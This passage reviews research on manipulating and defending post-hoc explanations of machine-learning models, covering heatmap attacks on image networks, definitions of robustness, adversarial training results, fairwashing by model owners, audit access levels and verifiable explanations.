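Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network called SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They explained the predictions with Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, then searched for small changes to each image that would alter its explanation. No pixel value could move by more than a fixed amount (8 on a scale of 0 to 255 in their printed examples), and the predicted class had to stay the same. Some attacks lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, some moved the centre of the heatmap as far as possible, and some concentrated the scores in a chosen region. For comparison, they moved every pixel up or down at random by the full permitted amount.

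All three explanation methods were vulnerable. In the printed examples, the bright areas moved from the objects to parts of the picture that people would not consider important. Ghorbani and colleagues scaled the scores in each heatmap to add up to 1, so an attack could not succeed just by making the whole heatmap brighter or dimmer. They found the same weakness in influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most.

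Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose in advance what the new heatmap should look like. In one case, it spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated". They ran 100 attacks on each of six explanation methods, using the VGG-16 network. Each attack took two random photographs and altered one so that its heatmap would resemble the other's. A photograph of a dog, for example, got the heatmap of a cat. None of the classifications changed, and the median change in the network's whole output was about 0.001. By all three of their similarity measures, the new heatmaps closely resembled the targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. Results were comparable on three other networks.

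*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports a similar attack on networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. The explanations came from GradCAM, a popular method that combines a network's internal activations with its gradients. The attacker could again change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 and wanted every heatmap to show a square. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of the test images, and the networks still predicted the right classes. On average, the new heatmaps had a correlation of 0.95 with the square and 0.02 with the original heatmaps.

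These attacks depend on knowing the network's parameters. Noppel tested images that worked against one network on two others with the same design but from separate training runs. The average squared difference between heatmap and square rose from 0.056 to 0.273, close to the 0.286 for unaltered photographs, so the attack had lost nearly all its effect. An outsider without a copy of the network is therefore much less dangerous than these experiments suggest, although Baniecki and Biecek cite other attacks that do not need access to the model. A supplier who can alter the model itself is not limited by lack of access.

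Limiting the attacker to part of the image also helps the defender. In another of Noppel's tests, the attacker could not change one quarter of each image. For the Gradients method, the explanation differed from the attacker's target by 0.199 in that quarter and by 0.132 in the opposite quarter.

### Kinks in the network

Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the weakness to the shape of the function a network computes. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. The resulting function consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks. Its gradient is constant on each piece but can change abruptly at a kink.

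A small change to an image can change its explanation even when the output stays the same. For example, a made-up network takes two pixels and outputs the larger value. For the image (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first pixel gets all the credit. For the image (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the second pixel gets all the credit. A network for photographs has many regions of input space with different gradients, and an attacker can search for one near the original image where the gradient looks very different.

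If the network uses smooth units, the explanation can change only gradually. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac1\beta\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta x}\bigr),$$

which is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and has a gentler bend when $\beta$ is small. Let $h$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Under some conditions on the network, they prove that

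$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along which the output stays constant, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface that contains those paths, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Halving $\beta$ halves the final bound. As $\beta$ grows and the units approach ReLUs, the bound grows without limit, so it no longer provides a guarantee.

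Their defence computes the heatmap from a smoothed copy of the network, with $\beta$ around 1, and uses the original for predictions. This recovered the original heatmaps from attacked images for every heatmap method they considered. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed heatmap directly, but with much less success. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 copies.

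Smoothing makes the explanation more robust, but less faithful because the heatmap now explains a slightly different network. In the two-pixel example with $\beta=1$, the gradient is about (0.5025, 0.4975) for the first image and (0.4975, 0.5025) for the second. It hardly changes between the images, but it gives both pixels about equal credit when only one of them determined the original network's output. The smoothed network's output is also 1.69 instead of 1.00.

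### Measuring the change

Researchers measure how much an explanation has changed in several ways, and the same attack can look severe by one measure and mild by another. Suppose an explanation gives four regions of an image the scores (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), and altering the image by a distance of 0.02 changes the scores to (0.10, 0.28, 0.32, 0.30).

The top-$k$ overlap, also used in the malware study, compares only the $k$ highest-ranked features. The top two regions were the first and second, and are now the third and fourth, so the top-2 overlap is 0. The top three were the first, second and third, and are now the third, fourth and second. The second and third regions are in both lists, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3.

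Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. If $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moves and $n$ is the number of features, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The four regions move by 3, 1, 2 and 2 places, so the squared moves sum to 18 and $\rho=1-108/60=-0.8$. This is close to a complete reversal, which would give −1.

The local Lipschitz ratio compares the change in the explanation $h$ with the change in the input:

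$$\frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The scores change by −0.40, −0.02, 0.17 and 0.25. The straight-line distance between the two lists is 0.50, and the ratio is about 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25. If the evaluator adds the absolute changes instead, the distance is 0.84 and the ratio is 42. Two published ratios are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of distance.

Max-sensitivity leaves out the division and takes the largest change that any alteration within a radius $r$ can cause:

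$$\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|h(x')-h(x)\| .$$

For $r=0.02$ it is at least 0.50 here. It may be higher, since some other alteration of the same size might do more damage.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch. For patches $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. The index needs to know where each score lies in the picture, so it has no value for a bare list of four numbers. Its purpose is to match human perception, but Noppel warns that its assumptions suit natural photographs better than heatmaps.

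The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack reaches a stated goal. If the goal is to push the overlap below one half, the attack on the four regions succeeded for the top-2 overlap but failed for the top-3 overlap.

In a second example, rank and distance give very different results. If an alteration of 0.02 changes the scores from (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) to (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28), reversing their order, the rank correlation is −1, which is worse than in the first example. But the Lipschitz ratio is only about 4.5, because the scores were already nearly equal. Rank matters more to users who see only a short list of reasons, and distance matters more to those who see a heatmap.

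For heatmaps, researchers also have to decide how closely a manipulated heatmap must match the target to count as a success. Noppel asked seven people to judge whether manipulated heatmaps looked like the target, and set the limits that best matched the majority's judgments. The limit on the average squared difference was 0.084 when the target was a square, but 0.141 when it was a heatmap highlighting the right half of the picture. The judges agreed more about the square, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.73, than about the left half, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A success rate therefore depends on the chosen target as well as on the explanation method.

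### Twelve definitions of robustness

A definition of robustness has to state which pairs of inputs to compare and how similar their explanations must be. Noppel and Wressnegger call these two parts restrictions and constraints, and build a hierarchy from their combinations.

| Part | Name | Condition on inputs $x$ and $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Nearby | $d(x,x')\le\delta$ |
| Restriction | Same class | The model predicts the same class for both |
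| Constraint | Equal explanations | $h(x)=\gamma h(x')$ |
| Constraint | Similar explanations | $d(h(x),\gamma h(x'))\le\varepsilon$ |
| Constraint | Lipschitz | $d(h(x),\gamma h(x'))\le K\,d(x,x')$ |

The positive number $\gamma$ cancels differences in overall scale. A definition combines one of the three constraints with either restriction, both or neither, which makes twelve definitions. Each can apply around one input or to every pair of inputs.

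Removing a restriction from a definition makes it stricter, because it then covers more pairs. Equal explanations are also similar, and they satisfy the Lipschitz constraint for any $K$.

A Lipschitz bound also limits the total change. If the bound $K$ holds within a radius $\delta$, then for any input in that radius

$$d(h(x),\gamma h(x'))\le K\,d(x,x')\le K\delta .$$

With $K=25$ and $\delta=0.02$, the explanation can change by at most 0.5. But a limit on how much the explanation changes does not guarantee that a suitable $K$ exists. For example, an explanation might jump by 0.1 whenever a pixel crosses a certain brightness, but never change by more than that. Two images on either side of the jump can be as close together as we like, so no value of $K$ is large enough.

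Local robustness can also imply global robustness. If every input has exactly the same explanation as its near neighbours, and small steps can connect any two inputs, then all inputs must have the same explanation, which is absurd. Noppel and Wressnegger set aside this unrestricted definition as too strict to be useful. The argument fails if the definition compares only neighbours of the same class, because the inputs of one class may lie in separate regions.

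A Lipschitz bound that holds within a fixed radius of every input also holds between distant inputs, provided there is a point halfway between any two inputs. Images with continuous pixel values meet this condition, but yes-or-no features such as app permissions do not.

A guarantee for one image does not automatically extend to all images. The bound by Dombrowski and colleagues applies only in a neighbourhood where the inputs with the same output form a single connected piece. The suitable neighbourhood size varies from image to image, and Noppel gives a geometric example in which no size above zero works for every image.

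Noppel's thesis keeps the twelve definitions, drops an assumption from one proof and adds proofs that the remaining implications fail. It also corrects a slip in the 2024 paper, which in one place requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $K\delta$ when it must be at least $K\delta$. The thesis uses $\epsilon$ for the radius that the paper calls $\delta$.

Noppel and Wressnegger found two meanings of "attributional robustness", which correspond to different definitions in this hierarchy. Wang and colleagues use the term for the Lipschitz constraint, with or without the nearby restriction, while Ivankay and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues use it for similar explanations under both restrictions. The explanation that jumps by 0.1 meets the second definition with $\varepsilon=0.1$ but fails the first for every $K$. An explanation with $K=25$ meets the first but may change by 0.5 within a distance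 of $\delta=0.02$, which is more than the second allows at $\varepsilon=0.1$. A result under the first definition supports a claim under the second only if $K\delta$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

No single definition of robustness works for every attacker. The same-class restriction covers an attacker who wants to keep the prediction and change the explanation, but it offers no protection if the attacker changes both. If the attacker wants to change the prediction and keep the explanation, like the dishonest loan broker, a robust explanation helps the attacker because it is less likely to reveal the attack. The defender could require the explanation to change sharply whenever the predicted class does, but Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both. Anyone who claims robustness should therefore specify the attacker.

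### Random noise, deliberate search and proof

The robustness test that needs the least computation adds random noise to the image and measures the average change in the explanation. It can reveal that an explanation is fragile, but not that it will withstand an attack. Suppose a region's score depends equally on 10,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by a small fixed amount moves the score up or down by one unit. An attacker can choose every change to push the score in the harmful direction, moving it by 10,000 units. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 100 units (the square root of 10,000), a hundredth of the attack's effect.

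A deliberate search comes closer to the worst case, but it gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. In one of Noppel's tests, the attacker tried to change both the prediction and the heatmap of undefended networks. A straightforward search produced the desired heatmap for 22.6% of images, and a better search did so for 99.3%. An evaluator who stopped after the first search would have concluded that the attack usually failed. Attacks on heatmaps also need longer searches than attacks on predictions. In Noppel's experiments, the damage to predictions levelled off quickly, while the heatmaps kept getting closer to the target for at least 200 steps.

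Only a proof can give an upper limit that no attack can exceed, called a certified bound. Noppel gives two examples, both from 2019. One gives the distance an input can move before it reaches a kink. In the two-pixel network, the image (1.00, 0.99) is about 0.007 from the nearest kink, so the gradient stays at (1, 0) for any smaller change. This bound is exact, but it covers a very small radius and applies to the gradient, not to every explanation method.

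The other example, by Levine, Singla and Feizi, uses randomised smoothing. Their method computes explanations for many noisy copies of an image and combines them. This guarantees, with a stated probability, that a certain share of the top $k$ features will stay the same within a fixed radius. Noppel lists extending guarantees of either kind beyond gradient-based methods as an open problem. Noppel also thinks research on feature attributions is behind research on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change to get a different output.

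The two kinds of result are most informative together. If a search finds a change of 0.3 and a proof rules out anything above 0.5, the worst case lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The evaluator learns almost nothing from a proof that only rules out changes above 50.

### Training networks to resist

Adversarial training is a common defence for predictions. Developers attack their own network while training it, and teach it to give the right answer on the altered images. Noppel's thesis tests whether this training also needs to include attacks on explanations. The tests used the same small photographs, GradCAM heatmaps and limit of 8 out of 255, with three networks for each kind of training. The attacker knew each network's parameters and tuned the attack to that network.

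PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are established versions of ordinary adversarial training, in which attacks target only the prediction. X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART extend these with attacks on the heatmap and a penalty for changes to it. RAR is an older method of that type. CRC and ATEX also try to stabilise explanations, but without training on worst-case images. CRC uses random changes, and ATEX uses changes in selected directions.

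The table shows the results of attacks that tried to make the heatmap show a square while keeping the prediction the same. The last column is the average squared difference, on unaltered images, between a network's heatmaps and those of the network before the defence.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success rate | Change in ordinary heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0 |
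| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.044 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.036 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.047 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.099 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.045 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.095 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.093 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.050 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.108 |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped nearly every attack, although it included no attacks on heatmaps. Three of the four methods designed to train against such attacks mostly failed. They also took roughly 600 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with less than 100 for ordinary adversarial training. Noppel concludes that adversarial training for explanations currently offers little or no extra benefit, and leaves open why.

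X-TRADES stopped the attacks and lost only about four points of accuracy, but when the attacker also tried to change the prediction, the same networks classified only 3% of the images correctly. Networks given ordinary adversarial training classified 32% to 38% correctly, compared with none for the undefended networks, and still kept the heatmap attack below 1%.

The original heatmap can change a lot even when attacks aimed at the square rarely succeed. When the attacker had no target and tried only to change the heatmap as much as possible, the correlation between the heatmaps before and after the attack was 0.22 for CRC, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the three ordinary methods. An evaluator should therefore measure the distance from the original as well as the distance from the target.

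The defences also worked when the attacker's target differed from the one used in training. Networks trained against heatmaps that highlight the left half of the picture resisted attacks aimed at the right half, and vice versa. The attacks never succeeded more than 1% of the time. These results come from one small network design, one collection of simple photographs and one explanation method, so a hospital could not assume they hold for its scans.

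The last column of the table compares the heatmaps with those of the original network, to detect defences that succeed trivially. RAR's training penalises any difference between the heatmaps before and after an attack, so a network that produced the same heatmap for every image would incur none of this penalty. Noppel criticises earlier studies for measuring only this kind of stability, and adds the comparison with the original network. The comparison assumes that the original heatmaps were good, so a defence that preserves misleading heatmaps still scores well.

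### When the explanation ought to change

Robustness tests can also give a correct explanation a low score. The same-class restriction accounts for explanations that change because the prediction changes, but a model can also predict the same class from different features. In the two-pixel network, a different pixel determines the output in each image. The gradient is correct for both images, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong for one of them.

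This weakens the case that Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks exposed a fault in the explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek, citing the same paper, say the explanations are vulnerable fundamentally because the neural network is vulnerable. A better explanation method would not fix such a network, although smoothing might hide the problem.

The heatmap that spelled out a sentence is harder to defend, since no one would believe that the network classified the photograph by reading those words. Yet if a heatmap like this comes from the Gradients method, it correctly shows how the network would respond to a tiny change in each pixel of the altered image. That response may hold only for extremely small changes, but the user takes the heatmap as a broader explanation of why the network recognised a dog.

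A faithfulness test on both images can help tell these cases apart. If deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowers the score about equally in the original and the altered image, the network's reasons have probably changed. If it lowers the score only in the original, the new heatmap is probably false. Noppel suggests a similar check for spotting attacks, since deleting a square that has nothing to do with the network's decision should barely lower the score. Researchers designed these tests to compare methods over many images, so it is not yet known whether they work for a single image. It is also not known whether an attacker could produce a false heatmap that passes.

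## When the model's owner also supplies the explanation

A bank that refuses a loan has usually also chosen the model, the explanation method and the method's settings. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for holding the bank to account. The bank can compute several legitimate explanations of the same refusal and send the one that suits it, without tampering with the input or falsifying a calculation.

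### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Bordt and colleagues call a context cooperative when the people who provide an explanation and the people who receive it want the same thing. For example, a company that develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it gains nothing by misleading them. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. An applicant who is refused a loan might use the explanation to argue that the bank discriminated, so the bank does best to give one that nobody can contest. Job applications, university admissions and bail decisions can also be adversarial. Bordt and colleagues observe that legal debates about explanations mostly concern adversarial contexts, while many machine learning papers implicitly assume cooperative ones.

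People come to trust a human expert whose explanations keep proving right, so an expert who wants to keep that trust has a reason to be truthful. But an applicant refused by a bank usually gets one explanation and has no way to test it, so the bank has little to lose by giving a misleading one.

### Many explanations for one decision

People want explanations so that they can decide whether to trust a system, contest a decision, or do better next time, and an explanation serves these purposes only if it is correct. But a complex model has no single correct list of reasons. It computes a score from all the features together, and nothing in the calculation divides that score among them. An explanation method has to add its own rule for dividing it, and several rules are reasonable. The bank can therefore choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, as long as it is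 accurate enough. An examiner who checked each choice separately would find nothing false.

Bordt and colleagues illustrate this freedom on small public datasets. One model used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and they explained its prediction for one person with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE, which uses counterfactual explanations, attributed the most to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. A bank could choose one that mentions savings and leave out those that mention something more awkward.

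Changing the model also changed the explanations. On diabetes data, two models gave the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient where they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. But on a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

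Two models that agree on 94% of patients may use different features, in which case both explanations could be faithful. The comparison of four methods is better evidence because the model stayed the same, but the methods answer different questions. If a regulator specified the question, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend for loan refusals, the bank would have less freedom to choose an explanation. The experiments illustrate individual cases and do not measure how often a bank could find an explanation it liked.

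### Scoring a manipulated model

Distortion is hard to measure when the owner merely picks among reasonable explanations, because there is no undistorted one to compare with. It is easier to measure when the owner alters the model to change its explanations, because researchers can compare the model before and after. Researchers have made biased models produce innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations, as Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) note in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*.

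The evaluator should report accuracy before and after the model was altered, which shows whether the altered version would pass an ordinary performance test. The evaluator should also report how often the two versions agree, because two yes-or-no models can each be right about 90% of applicants and still disagree about 20% of them if their mistakes fall on different people. Finally, the report should include how much the two versions' explanations of the same input differ, measured for instance by their rank correlation.

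Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, turned that distance into a Fooling Success Rate. They altered three image networks so that the heatmaps changed while the accuracy stayed nearly the same. For a manipulation $f$ and an explanation method $\mathcal I$, the rate is

$$\mathrm{FSR}_f^{\mathcal I}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\mathbb 1\bigl(t_i\in R_f\bigr),$$

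where $D$ is a set of test images, $t_i$ compares the heatmaps for image $i$ before and after the manipulation, or the new heatmap with its target, and $R_f$ is the range of values that counts as success. It is an attack success rate for changes to the model.

Heo and colleagues tried four manipulations, each with its own $t_i$ and $R_f$. One made the heatmap highlight a fixed, uninformative region, such as the border of the picture. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest. A third moved the centre of the heatmap, and succeeded if the centre moved by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. The last swapped the explanations of two objects, an elephant and a fire engine, in pictures that contained both. For the swap, $t_i$ is the difference between two rank correlations. Suppose the new elephant heatmap has a correlation of 0.7 with the old fire engine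 heatmap and 0.1 with the old elephant heatmap. The difference is 0.6, which is above the 0.5 threshold for success.

The table gives the success rates, with the accuracy of the altered network in brackets. The original networks had accuracies of 72.4%, 76.1% and 74.4%.

| Manipulation | Heatmap method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight a fixed region | LRP | 87.5% (71.8%) | 83.2% (73.0%) | 26.6% (72.5%) |
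| Highlight a fixed region | GradCAM | 89.2% (71.5%) | 97.3% (74.2%) | 81.8% (73.7%) |
| Lower the top pixels | LRP | 96.3% (71.6%) | 61.5% (73.7%) | 53.8% (72.3%) |
| Lower the top pixels | GradCAM | 96.0% (72.1%) | 99.9% (74.7%) | 98.3% (73.1%) |
| Move the centre | LRP | 99.9% (70.4%) | 63.3% (73.4%) | 51.9% (72.8%) |
| Move the centre | GradCAM | 81.0% (70.6%) | 67.3% (74.7%) | 72.7% (72.4%) |
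| Swap, elephant heatmap | LRP | 94.5% (71.3%) | 34.0% (74.7%) | 0.0% (71.9%) |
| Swap, elephant heatmap | GradCAM | 1.0% (71.2%) | 76.0% (75.9%) | 4.0% (71.7%) |

No manipulation lowered accuracy by more than 3.1 points. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, which altered one image at a time, these manipulations changed the heatmaps for images the manipulators had never used. By this measure, the swap almost always failed on DenseNet121, although some of the printed heatmaps had visibly changed. Heo and colleagues think their threshold may have been too strict, which is a reason to publish the distribution of $t_i$ along with the rate.

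A changed heatmap could also mean that the network now uses different parts of the image. Heo and colleagues checked this for one DenseNet121 network with a version of the deletion test. Deleting pixels in the order of the original heatmap affected the original and altered networks almost identically, which suggests that the altered network still relied on the same pixels. Deleting pixels in the order of the new heatmap had less effect than deleting random pixels. The new heatmap was therefore false, and an examiner who could query the network might have discovered this.

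Using several explanation methods can also help. When the manipulation targeted GradCAM's top pixels, it succeeded against LRP on only 1.9% to 30.9% of images, depending on the network. An examiner who also ran LRP might therefore have noticed that the two methods disagreed, although methods often disagree even without manipulation. SmoothGrad was harder to fool. Convincingly changing its heatmaps lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 points.

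### High agreement, wrong reasons

An owner can also leave the model alone and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read. The usual test of a surrogate $e$ is its agreement rate with the model $b$ over a set of people $X$, which many papers call fidelity:

$$\mathrm{fidelity}(e)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb 1\bigl(e(x)=b(x)\bigr).$$

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the bank's model refuses all 200 who live in a certain postcode and approves everyone else. In that postcode, 180 of the 200 applicants have high debts, compared with 20 of the other 800. To explain the model's decisions, the bank presents a surrogate that refuses anyone with high debts. The surrogate matches the model on 180 refusals and 780 approvals, an agreement rate of 96%, even though the model ignores debts. If everyone in the postcode had high debts and nobody else did, agreement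 would be 100% and the stated reason would still be wrong. To tell which reason the model uses, an examiner has to submit applications that differ only in the postcode or only in the debts.

Fairwashing is the use of such explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues tested how much unfairness it can hide on four datasets, with four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. One measure is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. In every combination, they found a surrogate less than half as unfair as the model. The surrogates still agreed with the models more than 92% of the time for data on incomes, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. The credit card result is less impressive than it sounds, because the models' rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by only two or three percentage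 points. There was much more unfairness to hide in the reoffending data, where the rates for Black and white defendants differed by 24 to 28 points.

A surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is while still agreeing with most of its decisions. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate copies all its decisions except that it refuses 25 of the approved men and approves 25 of the refused women. It approves 275 men and 225 women, which reduces the gap to 10 points, but it agrees with the model on 95% of applicants.

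Aïvodji and colleagues also tested two ways an examiner might try to catch a dishonest owner. They fitted surrogates to the people who had complained and then tested them on other people, where the surrogates agreed with the model about as often. They also checked whether a surrogate would fail after the owner replaced the model. On the income data, one surrogate agreed with its original neural network 95% of the time and with three other models 93% to 95% of the time, so a steady agreement rate is not evidence that the owner is honest.

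The direction of the errors is more revealing. In the example above, agreement is 95% for both men and women, but every error makes men look worse off and women look better off. *Washing The Unwashable*, by Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, proposes a detector for this pattern. For each group, the detector computes how often the surrogate approves people the model approved, and how often it approves people the model refused. It raises an alarm if the difference between the groups' rates exceeds a threshold. The examiner needs the model's decisions and access to the surrogate, but doesn't need access to the model.

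Even an honest surrogate can understate a gap. If it approves a share $T$ of the people the model approved and a share $F$ of those the model refused, with the same shares in both groups, then

$$\text{surrogate's gap}=(T-F)\times\text{model's gap}.$$

With $T=0.95$ and $F=0.05$, a gap of 20 points becomes 18. The detector's threshold has to be high enough to allow for accidental reductions like this, so the detector can also miss deliberate ones. In one model that predicted reoffending, the gap was 21.4 points. An owner who knew about the detector could hide the whole gap at a threshold of 0.2, but could reduce it only to 10.7 points at a threshold of 0.1. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues consider this good protection, but a bank that can halve its apparent discrimination without being detected still has a reason to do so.

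### What an outside examiner can test

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, with grey-box access in between. They call access to training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests "outside-the-box" access. An examiner may get any of these without the others.

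| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Comparing decisions between groups and changing one feature at a time | Rare failures, and whether customers get the same answers |
| Weights | Computing explanations from gradients, searching for failures efficiently and studying internal representations | What data the model learned from and why the owner chose it |
| Training data and code | Checking who is in the data, retraining the model and computing alternative explanations | Which of several reasonable settings is right |

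*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that examiners should have at least query access, because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. That guarantee holds only if the owner uses the same model to answer the examiner and the customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) studies owners who manipulate their answers to pass a fairness test. Its consistency test detected one type of manipulation with 80% probability and another with 57%.

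Checking explanations can take far more data than checking decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an examiner, or a group of customers, who collects a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model in some region around the applicant. To test the rule, the examiner needs other people from the same region. If the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the population, the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 cases would contain on average 0.1 people from that region.

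They also give a procedure that works with about

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $\gamma$ is the share of errors that the examiner tolerates within a region, $\epsilon_1$ is the relative precision of that limit, and $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations. Even if every region holds 1% of the population, setting $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ to 0.1 makes the right-hand term a million.

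The region an explanation covers can become tiny when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with $d$ features in which a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 features. The example is artificial, and they expect some explanations of tabular data with few features to remain checkable. Their definition also doesn't cover SHAP. The proof doesn't address an examiner who can invent applicants, instead of waiting for a random sample, and so concentrate queries around one person. But customers who pool their letters from the bank can't do that, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only an examiner with more access could establish trust.

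Access to the weights allows tests that no number of queries can replace. Casper and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot flatters its users' politics by trying to predict those politics from the model's internal representations. If nobody can predict them, the model probably does not adapt to them. A bank examiner could similarly try to recover an applicant's ethnicity from a loan model's internal values. Success would not prove that ethnicity affects the decision, but failure would be stronger evidence that it doesn't than a few thousand answers with no sign of bias.

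An examiner who also has the code and training data can check that the owner ran the explanation method properly and can compute alternative explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that this would expose crude manipulation, but doubt an examiner could show that one reasonable setting is right and another wrong. The work would also take a lot of staff and money. Casper and colleagues propose protecting trade secrets by letting examiners run their tests through a restricted interface or at the developer's premises.

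### Testing decisions or demanding explanations

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. A bank has no interest in choosing explanations that reveal discrimination, and an examiner can compare approval rates without them. Their argument is convincing for discrimination between groups. *XAudit* (2022) gives a reason not to discard explanations altogether, since in its experiments they considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed. However, it leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work, and incorrect explanations are what an examiner has to worry about here.

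Testing decisions is less helpful to an individual applicant. An audit may show that the bank treats men and women equally, but it won't show one woman that the bank has recorded her debts incorrectly. Duties to explain, such as the US rules on adverse action notices, are partly meant to reveal such errors. Bordt and colleagues report several arguments for these duties. Kaminski and Urban want people to be able to challenge the grounds of a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that counterfactual explanations can help people understand, contest and alter decisions. Others point to the unequal power of businesses and consumers, or to the dignity of people subject to decisions by a public authority, who cannot go elsewhere.

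The ambiguity of explanations undermines some of these purposes more than others. If a bank tells an applicant that £5,000 more income would have secured the loan, an examiner can check this with one query. There may be 100 other true counterfactuals, but this one still helps an applicant who can earn more. The bank's freedom to choose among them does more harm to an applicant who wants to contest the decision, because the bank can leave out one that mentions the postcode.

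If the public will not give an owner such discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning complex models in favour of ones simple enough to read directly. They expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing them in an adversarial context.

### Explanations with a proof attached

Another approach is to make the owner prove that it computed the explanation as promised. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIME. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights but keeps them secret. When somebody applies, the bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify the calculation without learning the weights.

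LIME's random sampling would normally give the bank another way to cheat, since it could rerun the method until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number in advance and the applicant supplies another. Their sum determines the altered copies of the application, so neither side can steer the sampling. The proof also saves time by checking LIME's linear formula instead of fitting it again. If $l(w)$ is the error that LIME minimises, including its penalty for complicated formulas, and $g(u,v)$ is a known lower limit on that error, then

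$$l(w)-l(w^*)\le l(w)-g(u,v)\le\epsilon$$

shows that the bank's formula $w$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, $w^*$, without anyone having to find $w^*$.

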